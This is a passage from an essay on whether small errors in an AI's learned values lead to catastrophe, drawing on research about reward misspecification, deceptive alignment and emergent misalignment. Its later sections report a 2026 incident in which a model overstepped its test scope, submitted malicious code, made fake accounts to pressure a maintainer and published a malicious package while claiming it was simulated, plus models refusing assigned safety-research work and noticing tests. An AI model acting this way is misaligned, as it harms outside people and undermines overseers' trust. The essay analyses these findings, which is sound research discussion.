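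The theorems are about omitted attributes, so they don't address Grace's point about small perturbations. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) comes closer by considering proxies that depend on every attribute but are simpler than human values. Some of these are also catastrophic under a condition identified in the paper, so including every attribute is not enough to make a proxy safe.

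### A slight confusion of means and ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a fairly small error, of a kind that training plausibly produces, leads to the worst possible result. They start with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them but eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which, and may serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

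The formal example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it reaches an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state.

Suppose the goal pays 1,000 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full loop then takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 50 instead of −1, because people value getting there. Under this reward, staying there forever earns 50 per step, while the full loop earns about 10.3. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest the example allows.

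The 2ε bound still holds, since it allows a loss of 102 per step and the actual loss is 10.8. But no policy can earn more than 9.8 per step, so an error of 51 is large compared with anything the agent can achieve, even though it looks small next to a reward of 1,000. Anyone who says an AI's values are "close" to ours should therefore compare the error with the differences between achievable futures.

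Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing up means and ends has this effect in their example if the goal gives enough reward and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in, though they haven't proved this for realistic settings. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can make this mistake even with unlimited data. The method assumes that people choose for immediate reward, when they often choose for what comes later, so more examples make its estimate more precise without correcting the error.

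### Agents that don't look for their own errors

So far we have assumed that the AI searches for whatever its objective scores highest. In 2022, an alignment researcher argued that this misdescribes what having values is like. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing things she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. He would have a reason to look for ways to fool her in the first case, but not in the second. If he cares about working hard and notices that talking about video games will distract him in class, he walks away from the conversation.

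On this view, an agent's values can be rough because the agent uses them to guide its search rather than treating them as a test to beat. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small dispositions that lead him to candy, and he would still like it without the one that makes his mouth water when he hears the word. An AI that wanted to make diamonds would avoid plans that tricked it into seeing diamonds that weren't there, because those plans produce no diamonds.

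This is a good reply to the toy example, which assumes an AI that examines all million options and trusts every score, but it is less convincing for the hacked sensors. An AI that wants the world to be in good condition has no reason to fake the readings, but an AI that wants good readings does, and the two may behave identically throughout training. A critic also pointed out that an AI that wants high grades and an AI with values of its own both fail if they are imperfect enough. The first manipulates the grader, and the second fights people for resources to pursue its own goals. The researcher agreed that a superintelligent AI that cared only about something irrelevant would be fatal, but denied that all imperfect values would have the same result.

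### Following instructions instead of optimizing the future

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for long-term values that aren't exactly right would leave the world roughly worthless. But he thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and not give any AI the job of optimizing the whole future. He notes that even an AI with perfect long-term values would have reason to take over the world, since it could then do more good.

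Safe instruction-following depends mostly on how an AI judges actions. A rule against lying works more like a filter on actions than like something to maximize. An honest person won't make a statement if it would be a lie, and may refuse to lie now even if that will lead her to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares this to sorting pictures of cats, which needs a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

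He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI could still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it meets, much as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. Even if the most schmonest action differs from the most honest one, there is no obvious reason for it to involve seizing power. Long-term goals are different, because power helps with almost all of them.

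Carlsmith says he hasn't seen an argument that slightly wrong rules of this kind would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He guesses that they tolerate more error than long-term goals do, but he is open to being wrong. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than we are.

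Carlsmith also concedes a serious difficulty. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making a lot of money over ten years, and rules then stand in the way of those results. An AI that gives the rules too little weight breaks them when enough is at stake, and one that gives them too much may become too cautious to be useful. The AI may also find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover, a problem that alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying. The more routes to power an AI has, the less each prohibition helps, and Carlsmith grants that this would apply even to an AI whose scruples matched human moral ideals perfectly.

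## Can machine learning copy human values closely enough?

The two readers who proposed a formula for d measured it by what an AI would do with total control of the universe. Grace treats d mainly as a learning error, the gap that remains after people train an AI to have human-like goals. Engineers have some experience reducing such errors.

Grace's argument that d may be small starts from how people learn their own values. Children learn partly from examples, such as seeing a parent hand in a lost wallet. No two children see the same examples, and none learns from them perfectly, so some of the variation in adults' values comes from learning error. If an AI learns in a similar way, Grace expects its errors to be of a similar size, and people already live with errors of that size in one another. She also thinks engineers could probably make the AI's learning more accurate than a child's if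 they wanted to, since d gets smaller with more data.

The comparison with human learning works best if people learn their values mainly from examples. But a child has the same kind of brain as the adults she copies, and may need few examples because she is already disposed to draw the lessons they drew. A language model lacks that shared disposition, though it is trained on far more text than any child reads.

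### What pushes d up

Grace names two things that make d larger. First, training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned values won't fit the true ones exactly. Second, training might produce a deceptively aligned system, which has other goals but behaves as its trainers want until it is free to pursue those goals. She calls such a system a "misaligned mesaoptimizer".

More data helps with the first problem only if the examples are right on average. Suppose people rate outcomes from 0 to 100. Each rating has a random error of about 10 points, and a shared misunderstanding makes all the raters overrate one kind of outcome by 3 points. For that kind of outcome, the average of n ratings has a typical error of √(10²/n + 3²), which is 10.4 points with one rating, 3.2 with a hundred and 3.0 with ten thousand. More ratings barely help after that, because almost all the remaining error comes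 from the misunderstanding.

For this reason, the two alignment researchers who gave the hacked-sensor example didn't consider finite data the core issue. Another researcher told them he still worried more about too few examples, though he admitted this view was unpopular. The two answered that better models should more easily produce what people approve of, and that people can at least see this kind of failure and hold the model back.

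More training examples would not change the goals of a deceptively aligned system, because it already gives the right answer on every one. Grace accepts that such a system's values could be "just about anything", which would probably make d unacceptably large. She then says that if people avoid creating such systems, it seems plausible that d is very small, but she does not argue that people will avoid creating them. Someone who thinks training will probably produce deceptive systems can therefore accept everything else she says about d and still expect a catastrophe.

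### Faces and noses

Grace argues that machine learning rarely leaves out a whole component of what it learns. She compares values with faces, which image models generate without leaving out the nose. Her examples come from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows computer-generated portraits. She includes eight, without picking the best ones. She once saw a face made of neon green goo on the site, but says that almost none of the portraits there are blatantly odd.

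A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to the plan for giving AI values, and that people remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

Soares replied on Twitter that someone should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image" looks human. He explained that an AI can work out what a face is, but that if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

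Whether Soares is right depends on what "most face-like" means. The website's software came from training two neural networks against each other: a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from photographs. One commenter took the most face-like image to be the generator's most probable one, which you get by setting all the random numbers to zero. The image he posted was a normal face. Soares more likely meant the image that the discriminator scores highest. Earlier experiments known as DeepDream, which changed images to increase a classifier's response, produced bizarre pictures, and even a firm critic of Soares agreed that this method works badly.

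The critic argued that face generators sample from the range of realistic faces without maximizing a score, so they don't push toward an extreme where they could go wrong. He saw no reason why future AI systems should be different.

A defender of Soares answered with an example about essays. If you want a very good essay, the most probable essay is useless, because it is a single word, or one word repeated to the required length. You need a way to judge how good an essay is that stays reliable while you search for essays that score well. He argued that an AI acting on human values needs an equally reliable way to judge states of the world, and that this is much harder than producing typical examples.

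That seems right about an AI that maximizes, for the reasons given in the previous section. But an AI may not have to maximize to act well. It could work out what a decent and well-informed person would do, and do that, which is closer to what the generator does. Soares's test may also be too strict. Another commenter suspected that an image designed to excite a human brain's face-detecting circuits as much as possible would also look "pretty eldritch". If so, people would fail the test too, even though they recognize faces well.

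### Results that nobody has shown it

The two researchers who replied to Grace objected instead that a face generator produces more of what already exists, while people want AI to do things that no human has managed, and there are no examples of those to learn from. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for whatever a discriminator scores highest, which brings back the problem of Soares's strange image.

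Grace could reply that an AI may have superhuman abilities without having superhuman values. A system could learn more chemistry than any chemist and still judge the results by ordinary human standards. But it would also have to apply those standards to plans that nobody has tried, such as redesigning a government around millions of digital minds. For such plans, it would have the fewest human examples of good judgment to learn from.

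The two readers who discussed d also argued about faces. One asked whether anyone would trust the website's model enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer that relied on its concept of a face. The other said he would trust it to draw a face even if the world depended on the drawing. The first replied that drawing faces was exactly the task the model had trained on, and that acting in the real world would always differ from training in some way.

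They did agree that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a plan can look good to everyone and still be terrible. People can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly, since it only has to look like a face. Training can therefore correct nearly every mistake about faces, but only the mistakes about plans that people notice.

Mistakes about values could also do more harm than mistakes about faces. A bad portrait does no harm, and it gives the engineers something to fix. Suppose a model makes one serious error in every million outputs, roughly the rate the first reader guessed for faces. Ten million portraits would include about ten bad ones. If the outputs were instead ten million decisions, each of which could do irreversible damage, the chance of at least one disaster would be above 99.99 percent, assuming the errors were independent. Each reader's opinion of the analogy went against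 his overall view of AI risk. The reader who attacked it was less worried about AI than Grace, and the one who liked it put the chance of catastrophe at 60 or 70 percent.

The face argument is therefore good evidence that a learner with plenty of data won't omit a part of human values as large as boredom. It is much weaker evidence about rare errors, or about errors that people share with the AI they are training.

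### Knowing what people value

Several commenters thought that Grace's analogy missed the difference between knowing what people value and acting on those values. An AI may learn human values accurately, as it does chemistry, without any tendency to act on them. A good con man knows what his victims care about, often better than their friends do, and uses that knowledge against them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda notes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

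Grace's d is the distance between an AI's values and human values, so it is large for an AI that understands us perfectly but has different values. The face generator has no such gap between knowledge and values, because it uses its knowledge of faces only to make faces.

The commenters also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had expected AI to fail at learning human values. One argued that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to learn them eventually, but too late for what it had learned to be used to set its goals. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's example of an AI that people train to make them happy, which instead learns to value smiles and fills space with tiny smiling faces. He thought deep learning had shown that AI can learn such concepts early enough to be useful.

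Another commenter replied that he had been explaining about once every two weeks for a decade that the AI would know what people care about but would not care about it itself. He took the smiling-faces example to be about which goal training instils. A third commenter thought the record was more ambiguous. In 2008 Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of getting a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, which is close to how the program AlphaZero later learned to play.

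Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, tried to settle the matter with quotations. He agrees that nobody at MIRI thought AI would merely fail to understand human values. But he finds that they expected trouble with the intermediate step of writing down a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could. An AI that understands human values isn't enough for this, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent.

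Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, and called the scene pretty realistic. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, generally did what he meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that this intermediate step was easier than MIRI had thought, and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

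Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get superintelligences to model reality accurately. One of his colleagues had already conceded that they hadn't expected AI to have such good language skills before it could match humans at science in general. Another commenter accepted Barnett's point but noted that it dealt with only part of one item on Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He thought the remaining reasons were still more than enough to expect that everyone would die.

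Barnett seems right about the history, since a warning about a broom that takes its orders literally is a warning about specifying goals. His finding also supports Grace's argument, because it suggests that programmers no longer have to write a usable description of human values from memory, but it doesn't show that d is small. Barnett explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and a function that judges as well as an average person may still fail when something much more powerful than a person searches for whatever it scores highest.

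### Asking a model what it prefers

Since then, researchers have been able to study values in actual systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. A single function fitted the choices of larger models better, so it is meaningful to talk about an AI's values even if nobody designed it to have any.

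Some of the values were unwelcome. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that lives in the United States were worth less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan, though its answer to a direct question would deny any such preference. Grace had wondered what a small but disastrous difference in values would look like. This difference isn't small, and it came from ordinary training on human text and human ratings.

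The study measures d only on the subjects its questions covered, and only through the choices models state. A model that has to pick one of two sentences may reveal a ranking that it would never act on. The study also offers some support for Grace's argument, because when the researchers trained a model toward the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, the change carried over to questions outside the training set.

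### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's values can change a lot after very little training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or politics. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

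In a control experiment, the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code to teach a security class, and the broad change did not appear. This suggests that the change depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40 percent with other harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

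These experiments are evidence against the idea that d shrinks smoothly as data accumulates. A few thousand examples of one bad habit greatly changed the model's behavior in areas the examples didn't cover. But because those examples were bad, the experiments don't show that careful training on good ones would leave a model far from its target. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior in such models. If a model generalizes from insecure code to general malice, it may also generalize from honest code to general decency, which is roughly what Grace hopes for.

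### An attack the model called harmful

In the summer of 2026, a security test unexpectedly showed researchers the difference between knowing what humans value and caring about it. The test was run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

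Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a task to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model through simulated versions of the same test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. It frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. UK AISI found that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems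 were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic describes a separate incident with the same pattern, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

Mythos 5's answers to questions about harm would have suggested a reassuringly small distance d. Its conduct suggested a larger one, because it often went ahead despite what it knew about harm. This is the strongest evidence here against treating good answers, like those that impressed Barnett, as a sign of good values.

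The incident is weaker evidence about what such a model would do with the future. The agent was trying to finish an assigned task, and Anthropic describes the fault as recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. A deceptively aligned system would instead have a hidden long-term goal. The model's talk of simulation also makes its motives hard to judge. It may have mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, or it may have been rationalizing what it did.

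### When good training carries over

There is also plenty of evidence that good behavior spreads beyond its training examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings, almost all in English. The resulting model also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in that training.

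Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with some of the work. The researchers didn't want these refusals, but people can see and correct them.

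Results like these support Grace's expectation that people will mostly get what they train for, at least when someone is looking. They can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a widely used model may make millions of decisions a day.

Tests can't rule out deception either, since a deceptively aligned system would also pass them. UK AISI had a similar problem when it repeated the Mythos 5 scenario with newer Claude models. The newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.
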